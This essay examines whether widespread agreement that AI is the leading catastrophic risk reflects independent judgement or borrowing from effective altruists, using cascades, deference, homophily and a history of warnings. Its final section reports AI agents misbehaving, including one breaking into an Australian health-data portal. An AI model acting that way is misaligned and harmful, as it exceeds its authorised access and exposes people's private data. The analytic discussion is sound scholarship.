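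David Coady objected in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the principle is not always true. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who repeat the forecast may know nothing about the weather but know that this forecaster is usually right, so their trust is evidence. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Climate scientists can tell which colleagues know the subject, so their agreement on global warming would be evidence even if most of them took their view from a few colleagues.

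The objection is sound, but it doesn't mean that every additional follower adds evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that effective altruists are the decent judges of the example, and a 50% chance that they are mere enthusiasts who would endorse the ranking with probability 0.4 whether or not it is true. They would then endorse it with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, a ratio of about 1.7. If a minister who can tell decent judges from enthusiasts investigates the movement and decides to trust it, the ratio rises to 3, even though the minister has examined no arguments about AI. More ministers with the same skill would leave the ratio at 3, because the first has already established that the effective altruists are decent judges.

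Someone's adoption of a view on trust can therefore be evidence for it, and how much depends on what the onlooker already knows. Dylan Matthews trusts the AI safety community partly because its members forecast AI progress well. Someone who has already looked at those forecasts learns little more from knowing that they impressed Matthews. Barnett makes a similar point about a student who thinks a classmate is reliable and plans to copy her. His good opinion of her is evidence that her answer is right, and it would be equally good evidence if he missed the exam and never copied her answer.

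Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady and rejects the principle altogether. As Barnett presents her argument, she distinguishes people who rely on a source autonomously, checking its reliability and watching for reasons to doubt it, from people who parrot it. She holds that autonomous followers add support even when their opinion depends completely on the source. Parrots add none, but in her view this is because they are irrational, which is reason enough to discount them without a special rule about dependence.

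### Agreement without contact

Barnett answers Lackey with a case in which nobody simply repeats anyone else's opinion. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, while one woman, Dawn, uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the chance that it is male is 50%. It would be silly to be almost certain that it is male, even though everyone is equally rational and the millions may never have met. Barnett considers opinions dependent if one could have predicted in advance that they would agree, and anyone who knew the millions' method could have predicted that they would.

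Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, study the same problem in jury theorems, which are mathematical results about how often a majority is right. In the classic version, which goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, if 101 jurors are independent and each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the jury grows. But Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people can form their opinions without any contact with one another and still fail to be independent, because they have seen the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions rival theorems in which even very large groups stay fallible.

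In the running example, suppose all three groups look at the same evidence about AI, such as the same few striking demonstrations, and none copies another. The evidence is alarming with probability 5/8 if the ranking is true. If the ranking is false, the evidence is alarming, and therefore misleading, with probability 1/8. Each group reads the evidence correctly nine times in ten, endorsing the ranking if the evidence is alarming and rejecting it if not. Each group therefore endorses the ranking with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, as before. But three endorsements now have a likelihood ratio of about 5 instead of 27, and raise the onlooker's probability from 20% to 55%. A thousand unanimous groups would raise it only to 56%, because they would make it almost certain that the evidence is alarming, but the evidence could still be misleading.

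If a common cause such as the release of ChatGPT alarmed scientists and ministers separately, their concern too may amount to a single piece of evidence that many people saw. Anyone who has used ChatGPT and thought about its implications has already taken most of that evidence into account.

Shared interests can produce agreement too. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of papers with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company-funded researchers could have agreed without copying one another. The same may be true of researchers whose grants depend on AI being dangerous, and of employees whose salaries depend on the danger being manageable.

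Miller (2013) argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Judging that requires considering other reasons why researchers might agree, which he says include a shared bias and a common foe. Wright (2024) argues that groups of experts are less likely to accept a false hypothesis when they bring a wider range of critical viewpoints to it. By that reasoning, agreement between a virologist, an AI engineer and a nuclear strategist should count for more than agreement between three AI engineers, because people from different fields would look for different flaws in the claim that AI is the leading catastrophic risk.

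### Information cascades

Agreement can become nearly worthless even when every group does its own research and reasons correctly. Suppose groups state their views in turn, and each endorses the ranking if it thinks the ranking is more likely true than false. This time they start from even odds. Each group first runs a private study, which supports the ranking with probability 0.6 if the ranking is true and 0.2 if it is false.

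The first group's study is favourable, so the group reaches odds of 3 to 1 and endorses the ranking. The second group's study is unfavourable, which on its own would halve the odds. But the second group has heard the first group's endorsement and can infer that the first study was favourable. Its odds are therefore 3 × 0.5, or 3 to 2, and it endorses the ranking, as it would have done whatever its own study had found. The third group realises this and learns nothing from the second group's endorsement. It is therefore in the same position as the second group was and endorses the ranking whatever its own study finds, as does every later group.

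Economists call this an information cascade. A thousand endorsements have a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as if the other 999 groups had copied the first. If the ranking is false, the first group's study has a 20% chance of starting a cascade in favour of the ranking. About four in five of the later studies will then be unfavourable, but nobody will hear about them because each group announces only its conclusion. Coady, who defends a qualified version of going by the numbers, concedes in *When experts disagree* that the economics of cascades brings out an important truth behind Goldman's principle.

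Cascades are also easy to break. If one group published an unfavourable study, the public odds would drop to 3 to 2. The next group with an unfavourable study would reach 3 to 4 and reject the ranking, so endorsements would again depend on what each group had found. If all the groups published their studies, the problem would not arise.

Opinions are better evidence of independent agreement if people gave them before hearing anyone else's. Researchers who fill in a survey privately can't copy earlier respondents' answers, although they may have picked up their views from others beforehand. An open letter is weaker evidence of independence if people can see who has already signed. In the Delphi study of AI experts, the first-round ratings would be better evidence of independent opinion than the final ones, even if reading other people's reasons made the final ones more accurate.

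### Deference within the movement

The example treats effective altruists as one group that makes one judgement. The movement has many members, but whether their endorsement should count many times over depends on how they came to agree with one another.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, warned readers of the movement's online forum about relying too heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else and, with Bostrom, did most to develop and popularise concern about it. By 2022 he was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that a decent number of people were more frightened than they needed to be, and that excessive deference to Yudkowsky and a few other prominent thinkers might be an important reason, "either directly or through deference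 cascades". New members seemed most at risk, since they might not know how much opinions in the field varied. Garfinkel's evidence was mostly impressions and anecdotes, so it shows that deference happens but not how common it is.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster did not justify so much trust. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admitted to picking out bad predictions and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better.

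But someone can rank AI first without trusting Yudkowsky's estimate. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, percentage-wise, and still thought it plausibly deserved more attention than any other existential risk. Deference may have inflated members' probability estimates more than it influenced their ranking of AI as the top risk.

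One critic replied under the post that the movement had shifted strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was much better evidence about him than anything Garfinkel had listed. The shift is good evidence if members assessed his arguments, or watched AI progress and concluded that he was right. If they shifted because they trusted him, their agreement isn't independent evidence for his views. We can't tell which happened from the size of the shift.

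The same critic made a more useful point, that some people state the view they reached by themselves, while others state an overall view that already allows for what everyone else thinks. The second kind sounds more moderate, so people may trust it more and end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. To find out how many separate judgements the movement contains, someone would have to ask members for the views they reached by themselves.

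Counting the members of a movement who endorse the ranking is not enough to tell whether it is true. Suppose that 90% of members copy a leader who endorses it, and that the rest judge for themselves, endorsing it with the usual probabilities of 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Then 96% of members will endorse the ranking if it is true and 92% if it is false. In a large movement, a good poll could detect that difference. But 96% would also endorse a false ranking if 95% of members copied the leader. The poll is therefore informative only to someone who already knows, to within a few percentage points, how many members copied.

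Selection further weakens agreement as evidence, because people who find the case for AI risk convincing are more likely to join the movement or work on the problem, and people who find it weak are more likely to drift away. Garfinkel suggests in a footnote that, for this reason, even smart people who have spent time on AI risk may overestimate it on average. If everyone who rejected the ranking of AI as the leading risk left, the remaining members would all agree with it whether or not it was true, so their agreement would be no evidence for it (a likelihood ratio of 1). A better measure would be the share of people convinced among everyone who studied the arguments, including those who left.

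The reasons members give may not be independent of each other either. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspects that many people in AI safety let a general sense of how bad things look shape their answers to more specific questions, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to give it good values and how well governments will cope. Somebody who is gloomy about all of these may seem to have several arguments for the ranking when they all come from the same general mood. Heninger had no good data for this, and a spot check of a few pairs of answers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey found no obvious correlation. But those respondents were machine-learning researchers, and nobody had put a full set of such questions to the safety specialists Heninger had in mind.

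## Signs that separate independent discovery from borrowing

Several endorsements may count for no more than one, depending on how each group reached its view. Several other fields have had to distinguish borrowing from independent discovery, and their methods also apply to AI risk.

### Counting separate cases

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent in about 350 societies. He thought the customs showed that societies shift from the mother's line to the father's as they grow more complex. The statistician Francis Galton objected that societies with the same custom might have borrowed it from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor (*Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, 1889). If ten neighbouring peoples took a marriage rule from one source, they are closer to one independent case than to ten.

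Galton's problem is anthropologists' name for the difficulty of telling independent discovery from borrowing. A partial remedy is to study societies that are far apart. George Murdock and Douglas White sorted the world's known cultures into roughly 200 clusters of close relatives and built a sample of 186 societies from them. Neighbours in the sample still resembled each other, so by a crude rule of thumb it contains the equivalent of between 58 and 107 independent cases, depending on the trait.

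The Bletchley Declaration has the same problem. Its 29 signatories endorsed a single text, which is much weaker evidence than 29 separately written statements would be.

Historians of science study the opposite pattern, in which several people make the same discovery without copying. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls these discoveries "multiples" and mentions a list of about 150 compiled by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas in 1922. Cases are most convincing when nobody could have copied. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives an example from Merton's 1961 work, in which the chemist Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death and that other scientists made again.

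Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show independent discovery is possible but not how common it is, because nobody drew them from a full survey of ideas. Merton similarly noted that we know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. A list of scientists who came to worry about AI would have a similar flaw if it left out those who considered the danger and dismissed it.

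Independent discoverers also have a lot in common. Merton thought that scientists who worked far apart were responding to "much the same social and intellectual forces", and *Measure for Measure* notes that researchers can work separately and still rely on the same background knowledge. If two computer scientists came to fear AI without ever hearing of effective altruism, their fears may still have a common cause.

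Independent agreement can still be wrong. Merton says that a discovery is confirmed when several people make it independently, but he adds that people have occasionally reached the same error independently. *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism* (2021) goes further and rejects the intuition that people were bound to make the discoveries that several of them made independently.

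### Shared mistakes

Scholars who edit ancient texts often have dozens of handwritten copies and need to know which scribe copied from which. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct wording. Two scribes can both preserve what the author wrote without seeing each other's work, but they are unlikely to make the same odd mistake by chance. In the oldest surviving manuscript of the *Discourses* of the philosopher Epictetus, a stain makes some words on one page illegible. All the other known manuscripts leave those words out, so editors concluded that they descend from the stained one.

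People can think of the idea that a machine cleverer than people might be hard to control by themselves, and computer scientists were already discussing it in the early 1970s, so sharing it is weak evidence of borrowing. Sharing a misquoted survey, a peculiar thought experiment or an exact number is stronger evidence, because two people are unlikely to come up with the same one independently. For example, an official who puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6 very probably got the figure from Ord, directly or through somebody else.

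Suppose one in five people who borrowed their concern from effective altruists repeat an oddity of this kind, compared with one in 500 of those who didn't. Finding the oddity then multiplies the odds that a person borrowed the concern by 100, while not finding it multiplies them by only about 0.8, because 80% of borrowers don't repeat it.

Even when the oddity turns up, it shows only that someone had contact with a text, and they may already have been concerned about AI by then. The method also works badly when a scribe combined several manuscripts, which editors call contamination. The classicist Paul Maas warned that contamination had no remedy, and the same problem arises here because most people who write about AI have more than one source.

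### Neighbours and friends

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's decision makes another more likely to do the same. Governments can also adopt the same policy because they face the same problem. American state lotteries could have spread either way. A state that is short of money might start one whatever its neighbours do, but a state whose residents cross the border to buy tickets has a reason to copy its neighbours. In 1990 the political scientists Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry found that a state's own finances and politics helped predict whether it would adopt a lottery in a given year, and so did the number of neighbouring states that already had one.

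To apply this to AI, we would need to compare governments that saw the same chatbots but had different amounts of contact with people who held the effective-altruist ranking. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how such contact could work through an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and a policy goal. According to research that Belfield summarises, these networks are more persuasive when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when they have access to decision-makers, and when policy is at an early stage. If they spread concern about AI, governments that gave them better access should have acted earlier. Prominence is a weaker sign of borrowing, because a common cause such as ChatGPT would make AI prominent everywhere.

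Even a strong link between contact and concern would not establish that contact caused the concern, because people tend to associate with others who are already like them, a pattern sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas's *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) gives the example of Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, but they may also have become friends because both like thrills, or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

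Shalizi and Thomas prove that if the trait that leads people to become friends is unobserved, records of who knows whom and who did what when generally cannot separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends, and an unmeasured taste for thrills affects whom people befriend and how they behave. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of Joey's taste. Because they are friends, Joey's taste is evidence of Ian's, which helps to predict what Ian will do next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no effect on him. Taking Ian's own past behaviour into account does not solve the problem.

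*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives a more ordinary example. Two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both have recently been injured, and their injuries also change their weight. An observer who didn't know about the injuries might think one friend's weight gain caused the other's.

The direction of a tie does not reliably show who influenced whom. One test assumes that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody and a hidden trait shaped both friendships and behaviour. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimates still differed in the direction that the test treats as a sign of influence. One-way citations of effective altruists are open to a similar doubt. An official who cites Bostrom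 may have learned to worry about AI from his work, or may have been worried already and looked for a philosopher who agreed.

Copying can also produce differences between groups that look like the result of expertise. In a second simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, two kinds of people start with random choices and then keep copying their acquaintances, who are mostly of their own kind. One choice becomes associated with one kind of person, although nothing about those people favours it. So if machine-learning researchers worried more about AI than economists did, their technical knowledge might explain the difference, but so might talking mostly to each other.

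One way to tell influence from similarity is to measure the hidden trait, if it can be identified. Another, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis, is to find a third person who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but could not have influenced him. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than the third person's does, the difference is presumably due to influence.

### A procedure for AI risk

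These methods suggest five steps.

1. List the groups, including those that disagree, and write down exactly what each one claims. It is best to choose them before looking at their views, for instance by taking the most-cited researchers in a field, because a list of people who signed open letters leaves out everyone who refused. Each claim also needs its own history. A researcher may have concluded alone that AI could cause a catastrophe and only later taken from effective altruists the view that it is the largest risk.

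2. Date each group's first exposure to the movement's arguments, its change of view, and the new evidence that was available at the time. A first public statement gives only the latest possible date for a change of view. Surveyed researchers already gave a disaster a 5% chance in 2016, when few of them were saying so in public.

3. Trace the arguments and figures. Peculiar numbers and repeated mistakes point to borrowing. New arguments, or objections that the movement had not answered, suggest that somebody did some work of their own.

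4. Trace people and the posts they held, along with grants and fellowships. What an official thought before an adviser arrived matters as much as what the official said afterwards, since ministers who are already worried may appoint advisers who agree with them.

5. Look for groups with little exposure. They need to have had the same chance to see what AI can do, or their lack of concern may only mean that they hadn't seen it. Complete isolation is probably too much to ask for. Merton called the Robinson Crusoe of science a figment.

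The table lists what we should expect to find in a particular group if each explanation were the main one. The signs in the last three rows do not distinguish between the explanations by themselves.

| Sign | Independent discovery | Common cause | Adoption on the merits | Adoption on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern comes before contact with the movement, at scattered dates | Many groups change soon after the same event, whatever their contact | Concern follows contact, often after time for study | Concern follows contact or a trusted person's endorsement, often quickly |
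| Citation | Other sources, or the group's own work | The event or the new AI systems | The movement's arguments, with objections and replies | The movement's leading figures and conclusions |
| Personnel | No links before the change of view | Links no more common among the worried | Links common, but concern survives when those people leave | Links common, and concern fades when those people leave |
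| Content of the argument | Different reasoning, figures and examples | Reasoning about what the event revealed | The movement's reasoning, with some parts changed or rejected | The movement's conclusions, figures and mistakes, unchanged |
| Unexposed groups | Some reach the same view | About as worried as exposed groups, if they saw the event | Little concern until they hear and assess the case | Little concern until someone they trust endorses the view |
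| No citation of the movement (does not discriminate) | Fits | Fits | Fits, if the source is forgotten or too familiar to cite | Fits, if the source is forgotten or unwelcome |
| A citation of the movement (does not discriminate) | Fits, if the group found the work later | Fits, if the group found the work later | Fits | Fits |
| More concern among people with more exposure (does not discriminate) | Fits, if worried people seek out the movement | Fits, if worried people seek out the movement | Fits | Fits |

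Timing, personnel and unexposed groups are more useful for distinguishing diffusion from the other two explanations than for distinguishing its two forms. The content of the argument is the most useful of the five signs for telling whether people assessed the argument before adopting it, because someone who assesses an argument usually changes something in it.

### Signs that fit several explanations

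A missing citation sometimes reflects independent discovery. The economist Rakesh Vohra and a co-author published a paper on choosing between forecasts and then learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s. Vohra said none of the discoverers had realised their work was not original (Kolata 2006, *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*).

But people also forget where they got an idea, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Merton gives the example of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, whose 1956 textbook with Harry Roberts numbered its tables by the page they appeared on. An economist wrote to him that a 1932 handbook had already done this. Wallis was almost certain that the handbook was among the books his predecessor had left in his office. He could not remember opening it, but thought he might have seen the numbering, forgotten it and later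 thought it up "fresh". A scientist who heard about AI risk at a party in 2014 could easily forget the conversation and later believe they had thought of the idea themselves.

Citations are no more reliable as a sign of trust. Writers cite people they disagree with, and people who turn out to have had the same idea first. Merton quotes Freud, who discovered that an Englishman's 1863 book had anticipated much of his interpretation of Michelangelo's statue of Moses. Freud was sorry to have lost the credit, but then pleased by the "unexpected confirmation" of his opinion. A citation index would link the two men without showing that Freud had reached his view before he found the book.

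If people who have read more of the arguments about AI risk are more concerned, the arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have read more because they were already worried. Asking people for their views before and after they encounter the arguments helps, but those who choose to attend a talk on AI risk might have changed their minds anyway. Showing the arguments to a randomly chosen half of the participants removes that problem, because the two halves should otherwise be alike.

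Such an experiment would not show whether people were persuaded by the argument or by the person who made it. Researchers could test this by naming a respected author to only some participants, and by giving some a version of the argument with a serious flaw. If the flawed version persuaded just as many people, agreement with the original would be poor evidence that it is sound.

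## Comparing dates of concern, contact and new evidence

People were warning about intelligent machines long before effective altruism took its name in 2011. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces the idea back to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler wrote that machines were evolving far faster than living things. Butler thought that if people kept industrialising, they would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

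These seven warnings also predate effective altruism, so nobody could have borrowed them from the movement. But none of them clearly puts AI above other dangers, which a warning must do to anticipate the movement's ranking.

| Who and when | Warned about AI? | Ranked AI first? |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1951 | Yes, machines would eventually take control | Made no comparison |
| Norbert Wiener, 1960 | Yes, machines might pursue the wrong goal too fast to stop | Made no comparison |
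| I. J. Good, 1965 | Only in a proviso about control | No, he thought human survival depended on building it |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Yes, including extinction | Made no comparison, but came closest |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | Yes | No, he grouped it with genetic engineering and nanotechnology |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | Yes, as one threat among several | No |
| Richard Posner, 2004 | Briefly | No, he set it aside as decades away |

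### Seven early warnings

Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, thought that thinking machines, once built, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". But *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), a sceptical article, quotes his view that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly be "within the next millennium".

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that a machine might pursue the goal people gave it rather than the one they wanted, and act so fast that they notice too late to turn it off. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that had learned from war games could sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener was thinking of machines that would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons, so for him AI and nuclear war were partly the same danger.

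Good at first believed almost the opposite of the ranking. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat explains that Good hoped it would solve problems such as war and the nuclear arms race. Barrat also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. Good had changed his mind 13 years before effective altruism had a name, but hardly anyone saw the note, so it can't have influenced many people.

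In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. Someone who believed that would have little reason to worry about asteroids. But Vinge named extinction as only one possibility, and some of his routes to superhuman intelligence, such as people working ever more closely with computers, need not be catastrophic.

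In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried most that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might all be able to replicate themselves. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, but a good deal of the essay is about plagues and about nanomachines that devour the biosphere.

Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, included super-intelligent robots in his book *Our Final Century*, according to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*. But when he set out the book's theme for a newspaper in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), he stressed engineered viruses and embittered loners, and did not name AI as a threat. In a later talk printed in the New Statesman (2014), he said he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out.

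Posner, an American judge, examined four risks in detail: asteroids, accidents in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, reports that Posner dismissed superintelligent machines because they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance. He still feared, in words quoted by Mises Daily, that robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". Since he dismissed the threat as distant, faster progress in AI would have given him a reason to reconsider it.

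These seven people were not independent of one another either. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler. Good worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and the two discussed intelligent machines. Vinge quoted Good.

Joy dated his alarm to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. He then read more and took his worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In summer 1999 he learned from a physicist that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, which persuaded him that computers could keep improving until about 2030. Contact came first and new evidence second, but both came before his essay. The dates alone don't show whether he adopted the view on its merits. His account suggests he did, because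 he looked for a second opinion and stayed worried after hearing one that should have reassured him.

### Where the movement got its concern

The view that AI is the leading catastrophic risk seems to have taken shape between 2000 and 2008, in a small circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. The Singularity Institute started in California in 2000 to build a "friendly" AI, and Yudkowsky, its researcher, published a long treatise on the subject the following year. According to Pueyo, the later habit of expecting the first superintelligence to be either friendly or hostile, with little in between, comes from that treatise. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published a history of transhumanist thought. From 2006 the Singularity Institute hosted a yearly summit that Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had started.

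Not all transhumanists shared the fear. In *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, written when Joy's essay came out, a member of the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, called the essay thoughtful but "quite anti-extropian". But in *Catastrophe*, a January 2005 review on an investor's blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed that Posner gave AI so little attention, and guessed that a lawyer had little to offer on what was really an engineering problem.

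In 2008, three years before effective altruism had a name, participants at Bostrom's conference ranked AI joint first among extinction risks. Ord, who produced the movement's best-known ranking of risks, worked at Bostrom's institute. Effective altruists therefore got their concern about AI largely from people who already held it. Yudkowsky's influence among them also suggests this.

In the earlier model of copying, the circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky is the first judge, and effective altruists are one of the later groups. Bostrom's view and the movement's should count as two endorsements only if members assessed his arguments for themselves. The movement's slow shift from global health to AI could mean that they did, since people who study a case usually take a while to accept it. It could also mean that new members arrived who already accepted his arguments.

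The ideas in this circle may also have had an older source. The post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, notes that Wiener's 1960 article overlaps strongly with the site's discussions of AI risk. LessWrong's members could have rediscovered Wiener's point, or absorbed it from books and conversations without knowing it was his.

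Two of the early warners later had contact with the same circle. Posner's *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008) is a chapter in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. Rees co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who has funded AI safety. The centre's main topic was AI, and Rees wrote *How soon will robots take over the world?* about twelve years after his book. Anything either man said about AI after this contact is weak evidence of independence. Their earlier statements are better evidence, but they don't support ranking AI as the leading catastrophic risk.

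### The wave of 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a bestseller. In August, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Most public figures who have voiced concern about AI have not ranked it above all other risks, but Musk did so within months of recommending the book that made the case for that ranking.

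In January 2015 Bill Gates said he was concerned about superintelligence, though he expected it to become a problem only a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs. He said he agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand why some people were not concerned. Later that year he also recommended Bostrom's book. Gates did not compare AI with other dangers, and his statement is hard to treat as independent of Musk's because he named Musk in it.

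This is roughly the pattern diffusion would produce, since in 2014 AI was still weak and a persuasive book had just appeared. Even in 2020, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that existing systems were too limited to pose an existential risk, so nobody in 2014 can have been reacting to a system that posed one.

The wave began before *Superintelligence* came out, however. In April 2014, three months before publication, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that dismissing superintelligence as science fiction might be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, formed in May. These people could have encountered Bostrom's ideas earlier, since he had been publishing them for over a decade, so the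 book's publication date does not show when they first did.

AI had also made some progress. Deep learning had begun to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and some people may have worked out for themselves where that could lead. But many others saw the same results and stayed calm. *Mocking AI Panic*, for example, argued that pundits were overstating how far AI had come. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Pueyo notes that they apparently took human-level AI for granted but were more sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine rapidly improves itself, though some panellists wanted more research on it.

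The book also may not have made AI researchers much more worried. The probabilities they gave to a catastrophe show no obvious jump between Müller and Bostrom's survey, which was done before the book came out, and AI Impacts' 2016 survey, though the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

In January 2015, many researchers signed an open letter that was milder than Musk's earlier statements. The letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called research on making AI robust and beneficial important and timely. An accompanying document added that few would argue with great confidence that the chance of building systems better than people at most mental tasks was negligible. A signatory could accept all of this and still worry more about pandemics. The same month, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research.

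Some people who took up the subject in those years changed the argument. Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, drew on Bostrom's book but objected that Bostrom and others treated the danger as a technical problem of giving machines the right goals. In Pueyo's thought experiment, programmers solve that problem, but competition between firms still produces AI that serves companies' growth at everyone else's expense. Pueyo took the topic from others but rebuilt the argument around a theory of markets, which suggests that Pueyo adopted the concern on its merits.

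### The wave of 2023

A good book and famous supporters were not enough to make extinction a normal topic in AI research soon after 2015. In 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length.

They suggested four reasons:

- Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that it is a hard goal for any single researcher.
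- Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most of the relevant research also helped with smaller problems, so researchers explained it by those.
- Science fiction had popularised the idea first, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

The last two reasons mean that researchers could be worried without saying so in their papers. Critch and Krueger list a 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, whose writers had surely thought about existential risk. Critch and Krueger also mention a large volume of informal writing on the subject. Anyone curious enough to look could therefore find the arguments, but a researcher could read the field's technical agendas without meeting them in full.

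OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and company leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and in November governments met at Bletchley. *Superintelligence* had made much the same arguments almost nine years before the statement, so the timing is good evidence that the new systems caused much of the rise in concern.

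Some of these people had probably heard the arguments years before. A researcher who distrusts abstract reasoning about machines that don't exist might read Bostrom's book in 2014 but accept its conclusion only after talking to GPT-4. In that case both the contact and the new evidence were necessary, so neither can be singled out as the real cause.

But ChatGPT does not seem to have convinced machine-learning researchers that AI was more dangerous, since their median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys stayed at 5%. They did expect very capable machines sooner, so ChatGPT may have made an old worry more urgent or less embarrassing to mention. I think the 2023 wave of concern among researchers was mostly a change in what they said publicly. Ministers and journalists may have changed their minds more, but no comparable survey tracked them.

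A common cause can also affect people differently if they have heard the arguments. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT raised the share of officials worried about extinction from 5% to 40% among those with contact with the AI safety community, and from 1% to 10% among the rest. Concern rose in both groups, but by 35 percentage points in the first and 9 in the second. Hearing the arguments may have changed how officials interpreted ChatGPT, or officials inclined to worry may have sought out the community. Getting real figures would have required surveying the same officials before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and again afterwards.

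Seeing ChatGPT did not necessarily lead people to think of extinction. Researchers in the London survey had watched the same systems improve, and most named a different top worry.

### Failures in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT was impressive but caused no catastrophe. If evidence is driving concern, concern should also rise after AI systems visibly escape people's control. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

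Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but outsiders could react only after learning of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes an agent that broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June. The government learned of it in September. A timing test that used the June date would wrongly count any Australian alarm in July or August as a response to the breach.

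Prominent people voiced alarm that autumn, including the Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and most AI researchers in a 2026 survey favoured a slowdown. Neither shows that the incidents increased concern, because some of those who spoke out had been worried for years and the survey can't be compared with earlier ones. AI also became much more capable over the same period, so even a clear rise in concern might not be due to the incidents.

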